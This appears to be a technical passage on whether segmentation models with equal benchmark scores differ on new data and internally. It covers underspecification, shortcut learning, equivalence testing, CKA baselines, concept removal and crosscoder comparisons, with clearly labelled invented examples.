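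Some internal differences between two models can never make them behave differently. Others don't affect benchmark results but do affect behavior on new images, after further training, or after damage to the network's weights.

| Difference between two tied models | Effect on new images | Effect after further training | Effect after damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels in a different order | None | None | None |
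| Rescaled channels, with later weights adjusted to compensate | None | Possible | Possible |
| Extra information that the readout ignores | None | Possible | Possible |
| Different cues for the same class | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Rescaling is harmless only while the weights stay fixed. Take the two-weight network y = w₂w₁x from earlier, in which weights of (2, 2) and (100, 0.04) give the same output. If η is the learning rate and g is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, a small step of gradient descent changes the product w₁w₂ by about

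−η·g·x·(w₁² + w₂²).

The last factor is 8 for the first version and 10,000 for the second, so the same step moves the second version's output 1,250 times as far. An optimizer such as Adam, which gives every weight a step of roughly the same size, would reduce the ratio to about 25. Fine-tuning settings that suit one version could still ruin the other.

Models with similar accuracy can respond differently to damage, such as deleting channels or rounding weights to save memory. Suppose one model has a single channel for a feature and another has two copies, each with half the outgoing weight. Deleting one channel removes the whole signal from the first model but only half of it from the second. Noise in the weights can instead harm the model with two copies more, since Braun and colleagues found that networks with duplicated units got worse faster under such noise.

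Information in directions that the readout ignores doesn't affect the mask, but a new readout could use it. If only one of two polyp models encodes wet surfaces in those directions, retraining the readout alone can teach only that model to segment them.

The difference in the last row of the table, using different cues for the same class, matters most in practice because new images are enough to expose it.

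### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on in-distribution data, meaning held-out data from the same source as the training data.

Suppose a polyp model scores each pixel using two cues, the shape of the surface (a) and a shiny reflection (b):

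s = w_a·a + w_b·b.

In the training and test images, both cues are +1 on every polyp pixel and −1 on every other pixel. Any two weights that add up to 2 then give the same scores, and so the same probabilities, for every pixel in the benchmark. On a matte polyp, where a is +1 and b is −1, the score is w_a − w_b. A model with weights (2, 0) finds the polyp, one with (0, 2) misses it, and one with (1, 1) gives a score of zero, which is undecided. Weight decay favors (1, 1), so it narrows the choice of weights but doesn't make the model detect matte polyps. More test images of the same kind wouldn't help either, because all these models do equally well on them.

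D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a misleading cue improves the benchmark score. For example, doctors draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and the marks may reflect information that isn't in the photograph. The most accurate model on such data has to use the ink, so we would expect two training runs to have the same defect, whereas underspecification makes defects vary from run to run.

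One of their experiments compared ten classifiers of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that differed only in their random initialization for fine-tuning. The measure of accuracy was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one. AUC varied more between models on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. The new camera's set was smaller (287 images against 3,712), but the difference in size does not easily explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly the same calibration (how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

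Accuracy varied more between models under some shifts than under others. Fifty ResNet-50 classifiers that differed only in seed had a mean accuracy of 75.9% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. The standard deviation was 2.4 points on heavily pixelated images and 0.3 points on images with altered brightness.

Differences from pretraining can also persist through fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT with five random seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to identify whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation between a model's gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in them ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models with the same pretraining seed tended to have similar associations.

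Later work showed that models can behave differently on data unlike their training data even if their features are the same. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) used Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumors in tissue images from several hospitals. Across ten training runs of one network, accuracy on images from new hospitals varied widely. The researchers then froze a trained network and searched for alternative classifiers that used its features. Accuracy on the new hospitals varied even more across these classifiers than across the ten runs. Ordinary retraining of the classifier produced almost no variation, so finding the alternatives required a deliberate search.

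### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data and the benchmark but not elsewhere. A segmentation model can use one to decide whether to draw anything, or which class to assign, even though it has to outline objects and not just name them.

Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, found such a case in fetal ultrasound. Clinicians add text and measurement marks called calipers to the images they save, but a model that guides a live scan has to work before those marks exist. The researchers split 3,775 images into training, validation and test sets, trained a network, and tested it on the test images both with the marks and with them digitally removed.

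Removing the marks could have damaged the images, so a second experiment used videos of 110 real examinations in which the clinician froze the picture and then added the marks. The anatomy didn't change, so the mask shouldn't have either. The table gives Dice scores in percent. The last two columns compare masks from before and after the clinician added the marks, for the original model and for one trained on images without marks.

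| View | Test images with marks | Marks removed | Before vs. after, original model | Before vs. after, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 76.97 | 70.85 | 89.07 | 98.39 |
| Abdomen | 82.06 | 78.85 | 94.75 | 98.53 |
| Femur | 93.82 | 91.84 | 91.51 | 95.38 |
| Cervix | 76.29 | 71.81 | 82.42 | 97.00 |

The videos are stronger evidence because the marks were the main thing that changed. A benchmark of only saved images would not have revealed the problem.

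Another shortcut came from the network's design. Convolutional networks usually surround an image with zeros so that the output keeps its size, which gives pixels near the border distinctive features. In a commonly used skin lesion dataset, the lesions are nearly always close to the center. Lin and colleagues found that a U-Net trained on these images tended to label anything near the border as background. Training on randomly cropped images, in which lesions could appear anywhere, removed the effect.

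Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, controlled the strength of a shortcut. They trained U-Nets to segment land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. Background and bird type were unrelated in one training set and matched in 95% of images in the other. The test set contained equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background.

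The stronger correlation made a U-Net with a ResNet-50 encoder more likely to get the type of bird wrong, though the model still found most of the bird. The share of bird pixels labeled as the wrong kind of bird rose from 5.7% to 12.6%, while the share labeled as background rose only from 2.6% to 4.0%.

A benchmark with the same bias as the training data would have hidden most of this increase in labeling mistakes. If all the extra mistakes were on mismatched images, a test set with only 5% of such images would show a rise of about 0.7 points instead of 6.9.

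The experiment also included SegFormer's encoder. With cross-entropy training on the balanced data, ResNet-50 got 91.6% of bird pixels correct and SegFormer's encoder got 91.5%. With the biased data, the figures fell to 83.4% and 87.1%. This could mean that the convolutional ResNet-50 relied more on the background, but the gap between the encoders did not consistently grow under the other training methods. When Achara and colleagues added a Dice term to the loss, for example, the gap shrank from 2.4 points with the balanced data to 1.8 with the biased data.

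### Close scores that separate at another hospital

*Self-supervised learning improves robustness of deep learning lung tumor segmentation* (Jiang, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2024) compared two ways of pretraining the same networks. One used 377 CT scans without their labels. The other used 10,412 scans of many body parts and diseases. Both versions then learned to segment lung tumors from the same 377 scans, this time with labels.

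The two versions of a network with a Swin encoder had mean Dice scores of 0.74 and 0.75 on patients with late-stage cancer (p = 0.32). On patients with early-stage cancer, the version with more varied pretraining scored higher, at 0.69 compared with 0.63 (p < 0.0001). Neither test set was strictly in-distribution, but the late-stage set was closer to the training data, which came from patients with locally advanced tumors.

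The same change in pretraining had little effect on a plain vision transformer. Its two versions scored 0.71 and 0.72 on late-stage cancer and remained close on early-stage cancer, at 0.64 and 0.66.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the models on a scan of an artificial chest containing eight lesions. Both Swin versions had a Dice of 0.86, but one detected four lesions and the other detected seven. The Dice scores covered only the lesions each model detected, which partly explains why the scores were equal.

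Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, reported a broader comparison between U-Nets they trained from scratch and DINOv2, an encoder pretrained on 142 million unlabeled photographs. They adapted DINOv2 with LoRA, which trains small additions to some of the weight matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They chose all settings using in-distribution data, then tested the models on images from other institutions.

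| Test set | Source | Plain U-Net, mean Dice | Adapted DINOv2, mean Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kvasir, polyps | Familiar | 0.880 | 0.888 |
| CVC-ClinicDB, polyps | Familiar | 0.880 | 0.868 |
| CVC-ColonDB, polyps | New | 0.738 | 0.769 |
| ETIS, polyps | New | 0.632 | 0.698 |
| BUSI, breast ultrasound | Familiar | 0.818 | 0.803 |
| BrEaST, breast ultrasound | New | 0.655 | 0.713 |
| BUS-UCLM, breast ultrasound | New | 0.632 | 0.705 |

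The models' average Dice differs by only 0.002 on the two familiar polyp sets, while DINOv2 leads by 0.049 on the two new ones. These results come from single training runs, but when Kutlusan and Li repeated one run with the same seed, Dice on new sources changed by at most 0.013, well below the gaps in the table.

The familiar breast set is less reliable because it has only 54 images and was also used to select the models. But the pattern was similar with less training data. With 119 breast images for training, a U-Net with residual connections was within 0.004 of DINOv2 on the familiar set and 0.104 behind on the new sources. On skin images, the plain U-Net trailed by only 0.008 to 0.038 on new test sets. There was no in-distribution comparison for skin, so it isn't clear whether those models performed equally well on familiar images.

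Even two U-Nets that scored about the same on data from one new hospital could differ on data from another. The plain and residual versions scored 0.818 and 0.824 on the familiar breast set, 0.655 and 0.646 on BrEaST, and 0.632 and 0.598 on BUS-UCLM.

The models also failed in different ways, which the mean scores don't show. On new polyp and breast images, the U-Nets more often marked healthy tissue as part of a lesion. DINOv2 completely missed ten of the 380 lesions in CVC-ColonDB, while the plain U-Net always marked something.

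DINOv2's pretrained features alone were not enough to match the plain U-Net on new polyp data. With its encoder frozen, DINOv2 averaged 0.614, compared with 0.737 for the U-Net. The models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so comparing them can't separate the effects of each.

Different features don't always lead to different scores, even on new data, as a comparison within DINOv2 shows. At every encoder block, LoRA moved the features further from their pretrained state than full fine-tuning did, as measured by CKA, so the two adapted models had different features. Yet their Dice scores, averaged over three seeds, were within about 0.013 of each other on all five polyp test sets, including those from new sources. The balance of errors did change, and on CVC-ColonDB the LoRA version had significantly lower precision, meaning that a smaller share of the area it marked was polyp.

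### When does a tie carry over?

There is also strong evidence that performance on familiar data predicts performance elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods to vision transformers, and compared their accuracy on in-distribution and shifted data. They used the probit function Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and found that many shifts closely followed a line of the form

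Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = α·Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + β.

The line explained 99.6% of the variance for a new version of the ImageNet test set and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. If every model were exactly on the line, any two models with equal accuracy on familiar data would also have equal accuracy on the new data.

But even when the line fits very different models closely, tied models can still differ in accuracy on shifted data. Suppose the shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points and, for simplicity, follow a straight line without the probit scale. If the line explains 99% of their variance, models typically fall 15·√0.01, or 1.5 points, from it. The difference between two tied models then has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. If the line explains 88%, that rises to 7.3 points. Some of this scatter comes from the limited size of the test sets,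 so the true differences may be smaller.

This helps reconcile the strong correlations with D'Amour and colleagues' results. Their ImageNet classifiers had such similar ordinary accuracy that almost all the variation under shift was scatter around the line.

Under some shifts, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy didn't follow a tight line. On Camelyon17, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% on data from a new hospital. For wildlife camera photographs, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so two models of different kinds with the same in-distribution accuracy would not be expected to match on the shifted data. On other data, such as satellite images, both kinds followed the same line.

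In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found less variation between training runs than underspecification might suggest. Their benchmark covers ten real-world shifts, including new hospitals, cameras and time periods. The standard deviation between runs averaged 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on familiar data, excluding two datasets whose shifted score covered only a small subgroup. Koh and colleagues suggest this may be because their training data came from several sources and they selected models using a separate set of shifted images.

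That average includes Camelyon17, where results varied widely between seeds, so a small average doesn't rule out large differences on a particular shift. Training on several sources doesn't guarantee that models will agree on a new one either, since the retinal models were trained on four types of camera and still diverged on a fifth. None of the ten WILDS tasks is segmentation.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a newer benchmark, tests segmentation directly. It evaluated 76 trained segmentation models and measured each one's lowest mIoU across 15 kinds of image corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. On ADE20K, it found only "some correlation" between this worst-case score and ordinary mIoU, and it reports consistent findings for average scores. Models with transformer encoders coped significantly better with corruption than convolutional ones. If a U-Net and a SegFormer have the same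 ordinary mIoU, their scores are therefore more likely to diverge under corruption than those of two equally accurate models of the same type. However, the benchmark compared existing models, which may also differ in other ways.

Two models can also stay tied simply because both fail. One standard type of adversarial attack, which makes small changes to an image to cause errors, reduced the scores of almost all the segmentation models to near zero.

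Two models that tie on familiar data are most likely to tie on new data when they share an architecture and pretraining, their training data come from varied sources, and many similar models have already shown a close linear relationship between familiar-data and new-data scores under the same kind of shift. Even then, a larger score difference should count as a tie on new data, because scores can vary more between runs there. In Kutlusan and Li's repeated run, Dice changed by 0.004 on familiar data and by up to 0.013 on new sources. The bridge-scan model described earlier also varied more between seeds on data from another sensor.

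How different new images look from the training data does not reliably predict whether an internal difference will change what a model does. Kutlusan and Li measured each test set's distance from the training data in DINOv2's pretrained features, and the most distant polyp set was also the easiest of the new ones. A small visual change can matter more than a large one if it removes a cue that only one of the models uses, such as calipers in ultrasound images.

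Two models with equal accuracy on one dataset are least likely to remain equal on new data when they differ in both architecture and pretraining and the new data come from a hospital or camera absent from training. For example, if a U-Net trained from scratch and a SegFormer with a pretrained encoder have equal Dice scores at one hospital, that is weak evidence that their scores will be equal at another.

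## How can two tied models be tested for working the same way?

Suppose a U-Net and a SegFormer segment cracks in photographs of concrete with nearly equal Dice scores. To test whether they work the same way, a researcher can check that the scores really tie, compare the models' errors, compare their representations, remove a concept from both networks, and edit images so that two cues conflict. The numbers for these two models are invented, while those from named studies are real.

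### Establishing the tie

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that two models are equal, so a study with few training runs can easily find "no significant difference" between unequal models. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the models differ by at least a margin δ, which the researcher sets in advance as the smallest difference that would matter. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) describes two one-sided tests (TOST) as perhaps the most widely used method. One test must rule out a difference of −δ or lower, and the other a difference of +δ or higher.

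| Invented example | U-Net | SegFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 10 | 10 |
| Mean Dice | 0.842 | 0.845 |
| Standard deviation across seeds | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The difference is 0.003, with a standard error of √(0.006²/10 + 0.008²/10), or 0.00316. With a margin of 0.01, the two test statistics are

t₋ = (0.003 + 0.01) / 0.00316 = 4.11

t₊ = (0.003 − 0.01) / 0.00316 = −2.21.

Welch's formula, which allows for unequal variances, gives 16.7 degrees of freedom and a 5% threshold of 1.74. Both statistics exceed it in absolute value, and the larger p-value is about 0.02, so the models tie. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval for the difference, from −0.0025 to 0.0085, lies entirely within ±0.01.

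With the same means and standard deviations but only three seeds per model, an ordinary test would find no significant difference (p = 0.63). But the 90% interval would run from −0.0096 to 0.0156, so the data would not establish a tie.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, describe a real comparison of two training methods, each run twice. Their scores were within 0.006 of each other on a 0-to-1 scale, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 did not establish a tie (p = 0.33). Given how much the runs varied, two runs per method had only about a 3% chance of establishing one. An 80% chance would take 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

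Their formula for planning such a study, for an 80% chance of success when the true difference is zero, is

n ≥ 17.1·τ² / δ²,

where τ is the standard deviation across runs. In the crack example τ is about 0.0071, so the formula gives nine seeds per model, and a correction for small samples raises this to ten. Halving the margin would roughly quadruple the number.

The margin should depend on the decision being made. Knopov and Shvai chose 0.01 because a smaller gain would not justify the extra complexity of the new method. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) set its margin at twice a tolerance measured in the same study. Researchers should choose the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could produce a tie in the crack example by picking any margin above 0.0085.

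The tie holds only for the average over seeds. The difference between a randomly chosen U-Net and a randomly chosen SegFormer has a standard deviation of 0.01, so about a third of such pairs would differ by more than the margin. The later comparisons should therefore use all 20 models.

The tie also applies only to this test set. A researcher can include the uncertainty from the choice of images by repeatedly resampling both seeds and images. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations with large variation between seeds, 95% intervals based on resampling images alone contained the true difference only about 53% of the time. Resampling both raised this to 94% or 95% with five to eight seeds, but only to about 84% with two.

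### Comparing errors with those of two seeds

A researcher can train ten U-Nets and ten SegFormers from different seeds, then compute the error-mask overlap for each of the 45 U-Net pairs, 45 SegFormer pairs and 100 mixed pairs. Even two U-Nets differ, so the baseline for mixed pairs is the overlap between models with the same architecture, rather than perfect agreement. If the overlap averages 0.70 for same-architecture pairs and 0.69 for mixed pairs, changing the architecture affects the errors little more than changing the seed does. If mixed pairs average 0.50 instead, the two architectures tend to make different errors.

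The 190 pairs are not independent, because each model appears in 19 of them. A permutation test accounts for this by randomly reassigning the architecture labels among the 20 models and recomputing the gap. There are 92,378 ways to split 20 models into two groups of ten. With three seeds per architecture, there would be only ten splits, so the p-value could not be below 0.1.

Models with similar features can still make different errors. SegFormer predicts masks at a quarter of the image's resolution and then enlarges them, so its outlines can differ from a U-Net's even when both models detect the same cracks. The researcher can repeat the comparison after excluding pixels near true edges and training the same type of simple readout on each network's frozen features at the same resolution. If the errors still differ, that is good evidence that the features differ in ways that affect the mask.

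If pairs of models with different architectures agree as well as pairs with the same architecture, the models behave alike on the tested images. The test is harder to pass if it also includes photographs chosen because the models disagree on them, as in the maximum discrepancy competition.

### Comparing representations with three baselines

The researcher next compares layers chosen in advance, such as the last layer before each readout. Averaging the U-Net's features over 4×4 blocks puts them on the same size grid as SegFormer's. Debiased CKA and nearest-neighbor overlap are suitable similarity measures, and each needs baselines from networks trained with other seeds, untrained networks and shuffled images.

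Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) show in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* why untrained networks are a useful baseline. They found a CKA of 0.99 between the first layers of two ResNets with random weights, but only 0.95 between a pretrained ResNet and a fine-tuned version of it. Similar images produce similar activations in almost any first layer, so both scores mostly reflected the images. The comparison used only 20 images, which may also have inflated the scores.

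Cui and colleagues corrected for this by computing how similar the raw images are to each other and subtracting the part of each network's similarity matrix that this predicts:

K_corrected = K − α·K_images,

where α is the best-fitting coefficient. The order then reversed, with 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained ones. The correction was most useful in early layers. From the fifth of eight blocks onward, neither version of CKA reliably distinguished pairs of trained networks from random ones.

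Training doesn't always remove this baseline similarity. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) found that the first layers of trained networks remained similar to random representations, even ones unrelated to their own starting weights.

For the shuffled baseline, the researcher pairs each image's activations in one model with a different image's activations in the other, keeping pixel positions fixed. If m of S shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, Gröger and colleagues calculate the p-value as

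p = (1 + m) / (S + 1).

With 999 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. The correction is also applied to the best match among all pairs of layers, but *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that this can hide real trends. CKA's chance level is higher for layers whose activity spreads over more directions, and the pair with the highest chance level tends to determine the correction. Debiased CKA avoids this problem because its chance level is zero for every pair.

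A score above the shuffled baseline shows only that the models have something in common, as almost any two networks do. The comparison with other seeds is more informative, but even there CKA can miss large differences. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted components from the representations of BERT, a language model. Almost all of them had to be deleted before the CKA distance from the original exceeded the average distance between two models trained from different seeds. A U-Net and a SegFormer could therefore be as similar as two seeds by CKA and still differ in many features. One check is to delete a known feature from one model and see whether the score changes.

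The researcher should also report how much the baseline varies. *Logic Before Language* (2026) did this for the pattern of CKA scores between a language model's own layers, and the pattern correlated above 0.99 across three seeds.

### Removing a concept from both models

A researcher can find out which features two models share by training linear probes for particular concepts, such as rough texture. High accuracy shows that the information is present, as long as the probe hasn't memorized its training examples. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a safeguard from language research: training a second probe to predict a random label assigned to each word type. An equivalent for images would group similar patches and give each group a random label. The real probe should do much better than the control probe, and better than a probe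 trained on raw pixels.

The same paper describes how Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses what a probe finds. They removed the probe's direction from the activations and measured the change in performance. If v is that direction, with length 1, and f̄ is the average feature vector, the edited vector is

f' = f − (v · (f − f̄))·v.

Every location then has the same value along v, and the rest of the network runs as usual. A new probe should confirm that the texture is no longer readable. In a U-Net, the skip connections need the same treatment, or they could still carry the texture information from the encoder to the decoder. SegFormer's decoder uses four encoder grids, so all four need it.

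Suppose probes for rough texture are 95% accurate in both models. Removing the texture direction lowers the U-Net's Dice by 0.21 and SegFormer's by 0.02, while removing random directions with the same variance lowers each by 0.01. The U-Net depends on that direction far more than SegFormer does, even though both encode the texture. SegFormer could still use texture, since it may also encode it in a nonlinear form that the probe missed.

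Boundaries are harder to test this way. The direction for "edge of a crack" probably overlaps with the direction for "crack", so removing the edge direction could damage the masks of any accurate model.

A concept can be readable without being used, for example if it lies in a direction that the readout ignores.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, demonstrated the difference in a vision transformer trained to count squares and rectangles. The model has one vector for each image patch and a summary vector from which it predicts the count. They used probes to read the count from these vectors, and activation patching, which copies a vector from one image's run into another's, to test whether the vectors affected the answer.

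| Vectors | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object patches, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Object patches, final layers | Yes, above 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary vector, middle layers | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary vector, final layers | Yes | Yes |

For example, two images contained the same square, but copying the square's middle-layer vector from the image with two objects into the image with one changed the model's answer from one to two. The pattern held over 20 pairs of images, but the test used only one model and very simple pictures. The result for the final object patches also depends partly on the model's design, because this model answers only from the summary vector, whereas a segmentation model's readout uses the vector at every location.

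A probe's weights are also a poor guide to which features affect a model's behavior. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a language model's truthfulness probe into features. Removing features chosen partly by how active they were changed the model's behavior 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as removing the features most aligned with the probe.

### Editing images so that cues conflict

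To separate the two cues for cracks, darkness and thinness, the researcher can make versions of each photograph with a dark line, a pale line, a dark blotch or a pale blotch in the same place. The table gives the average share of the edited region that each model labels as crack.

| Edited region (invented results) | U-Net | SegFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Dark and thin | 94% | 94% |
| Pale and thin | 31% | 82% |
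| Dark and round | 70% | 12% |
| Pale and round | 3% | 2% |

For the U-Net, darkness adds an average of 65 points (63 for thin regions and 67 for round ones), and thinness adds an average of 26. For SegFormer, darkness adds 11 and thinness adds 81. The models are equally accurate on ordinary cracks, but the U-Net relies more on darkness and SegFormer more on thinness.

Editing an image can leave artifacts that affect one model more than the other. As a control, the researcher can repaint a crack with its original color and shape, which should leave both masks unchanged. Varying the crack's darkness gradually also helps, because two models might respond alike to a small change but not to a large one.

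A difference in these responses is direct evidence about behavior, but it doesn't show where in the networks the difference arises. Activation patching can help locate the cause. The researcher copies activations from the dark version of an image into the model's run on the pale version, one layer at a time, and records where the mask changes. If both models respond alike to the image edits, they rely on darkness and thinness to a similar degree, but they could still differ on a third cue that nobody tested.

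### Searching for differences with crosscoders

Probes and edited images test only the concepts a researcher thinks of. Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, can suggest others. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. For each input it produces a single set of latents, zᵢ, and each latent has one decoder vector for model A and another for model B:

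x̂_A = Σ zᵢ·aᵢ

x̂_B = Σ zᵢ·bᵢ

If bᵢ is close to zero, latent i helps reconstruct only model A's feature vectors. For a U-Net and a SegFormer, the training data would be pairs of feature vectors, one from each model, taken from the same place in the same image.

Researchers first used crosscoders to compare language models before and after fine-tuning. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply them to models with different architectures, including Llama and Qwen. Standard crosscoders tend to learn shared latents because these reduce the reconstruction error for both models. To offset this, they reserved 5% of the latents for features found in only one model, fixing each one's decoder vector for the other model at zero. On artificial data with known differences, this method found more of the differences but usually produced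 more false positives.

One latent reserved for Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed Chinese Communist Party positions, but had almost no effect on Llama, even after translation into Llama's activation space. However, most of the reserved latents did not correspond to meaningful behavioral differences, and some of the useful ones appeared in only two of three training runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using crosscoders to find candidates and then testing each one. They also caution that when a latent is found in only one model, the other may still represent the same concept differently. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) instead designates some latents as shared and penalizes their activity less, which makes the remaining latents easier to interpret.

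In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found two ways a crosscoder can make a shared concept seem exclusive to one model. The usual training penalty can shrink a concept's decoder vector to zero in a model where the concept is present but weaker. The crosscoder can also represent the same concept with a different latent in each model. To detect both problems, they measured how well each seemingly exclusive latent, when rescaled, could explain the other model's activations. When they compared two versions of the language model Gemma, most of the 3,176 latents that seemed exclusive to the chat version failed this check. Replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only the most active latents largely solved the problem.

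The rescaling check uses the same decoder vector in both models, which makes sense for two versions of one network. A U-Net and a SegFormer have different channels, so a researcher would first have to find the direction in the second model that best matches the latent's activity.

Similar methods exist for image models. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a shared set of 6,144 latents on three vision transformers, including DINOv2. More than 1,000 latents were active about equally often in all three, while some were active only in DINOv2, including several that responded to lines converging in perspective. A latent that is active equally often in each model can still respond to different patches. On average, when a latent was active in one model, it was active in all three only 27% to 34% of the time.

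In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) learned shared and private latents for similar models, and some of their tests included a convolutional network. In their main test, on three transformers, shared latents alone explained about 54% of the variance and all latents explained 60%. The ratio of these figures, 90%, doesn't measure how much of what the models encode is shared, because the training rewards agreement between models and the split depends on a setting that has to be tuned by trial and error.

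None of these studies compared segmentation models. In the crack audit, a crosscoder trained on two U-Nets with different seeds would provide a baseline. If it finds 200 latents that seem exclusive to one U-Net, then finding 220 such latents when comparing a U-Net with a SegFormer is little evidence that the architectures differ. The researcher can test the most promising latents by removing them and by editing images.

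### What each result supports

| Finding | Strongest conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| No significant difference in Dice | The study did not detect a difference, so the models may or may not tie |
| The 90% interval for the difference lies within a margin fixed in advance | The architectures have average scores within that margin on this test set |
| Mixed pairs share fewer errors than pairs of seeds | The architectures tend to make different errors, because of their features or their output stages |
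| That gap remains away from edges and with the same kind of readout | The features differ in ways that affect the mask |
| Mixed pairs share as many errors as pairs of seeds, within a margin | The models behave alike on these images |
| Similarity is above the shuffled baseline but no higher than between untrained networks | The images and architectures could explain the similarity |
| Similarity is above the untrained baseline but below the seed baseline | Training probably produced some shared structure, but the models differ more than two seeds do |
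| Similarity matches the seed baseline on two measures, within a margin | By those measures, these layers are as alike as those of two seeds |
| A probe finds a concept in both models | Both contain the information in a linearly readable form |
| Removing the concept changes only one model's masks | That model depends on the removed direction, and the other does not measurably depend on its own |
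| Removing the concept changes both models' masks in the same way | Both depend on the concept to a similar degree at those layers |
| The models respond differently when cues conflict | They rely on those cues to different degrees |
| The models respond alike when cues conflict | They rely on those cues to a similar degree, within the range of edits tested |
| A crosscoder finds a latent in only one model | The latent is a candidate difference that needs testing |
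| That latent reappears across seeds, passes the rescaling check and changes the mask when removed | One model uses a feature for which the search found no linear counterpart in the other |
| Every test finds the models as alike as two seeds | The models work alike in the respects tested, but may differ in others |
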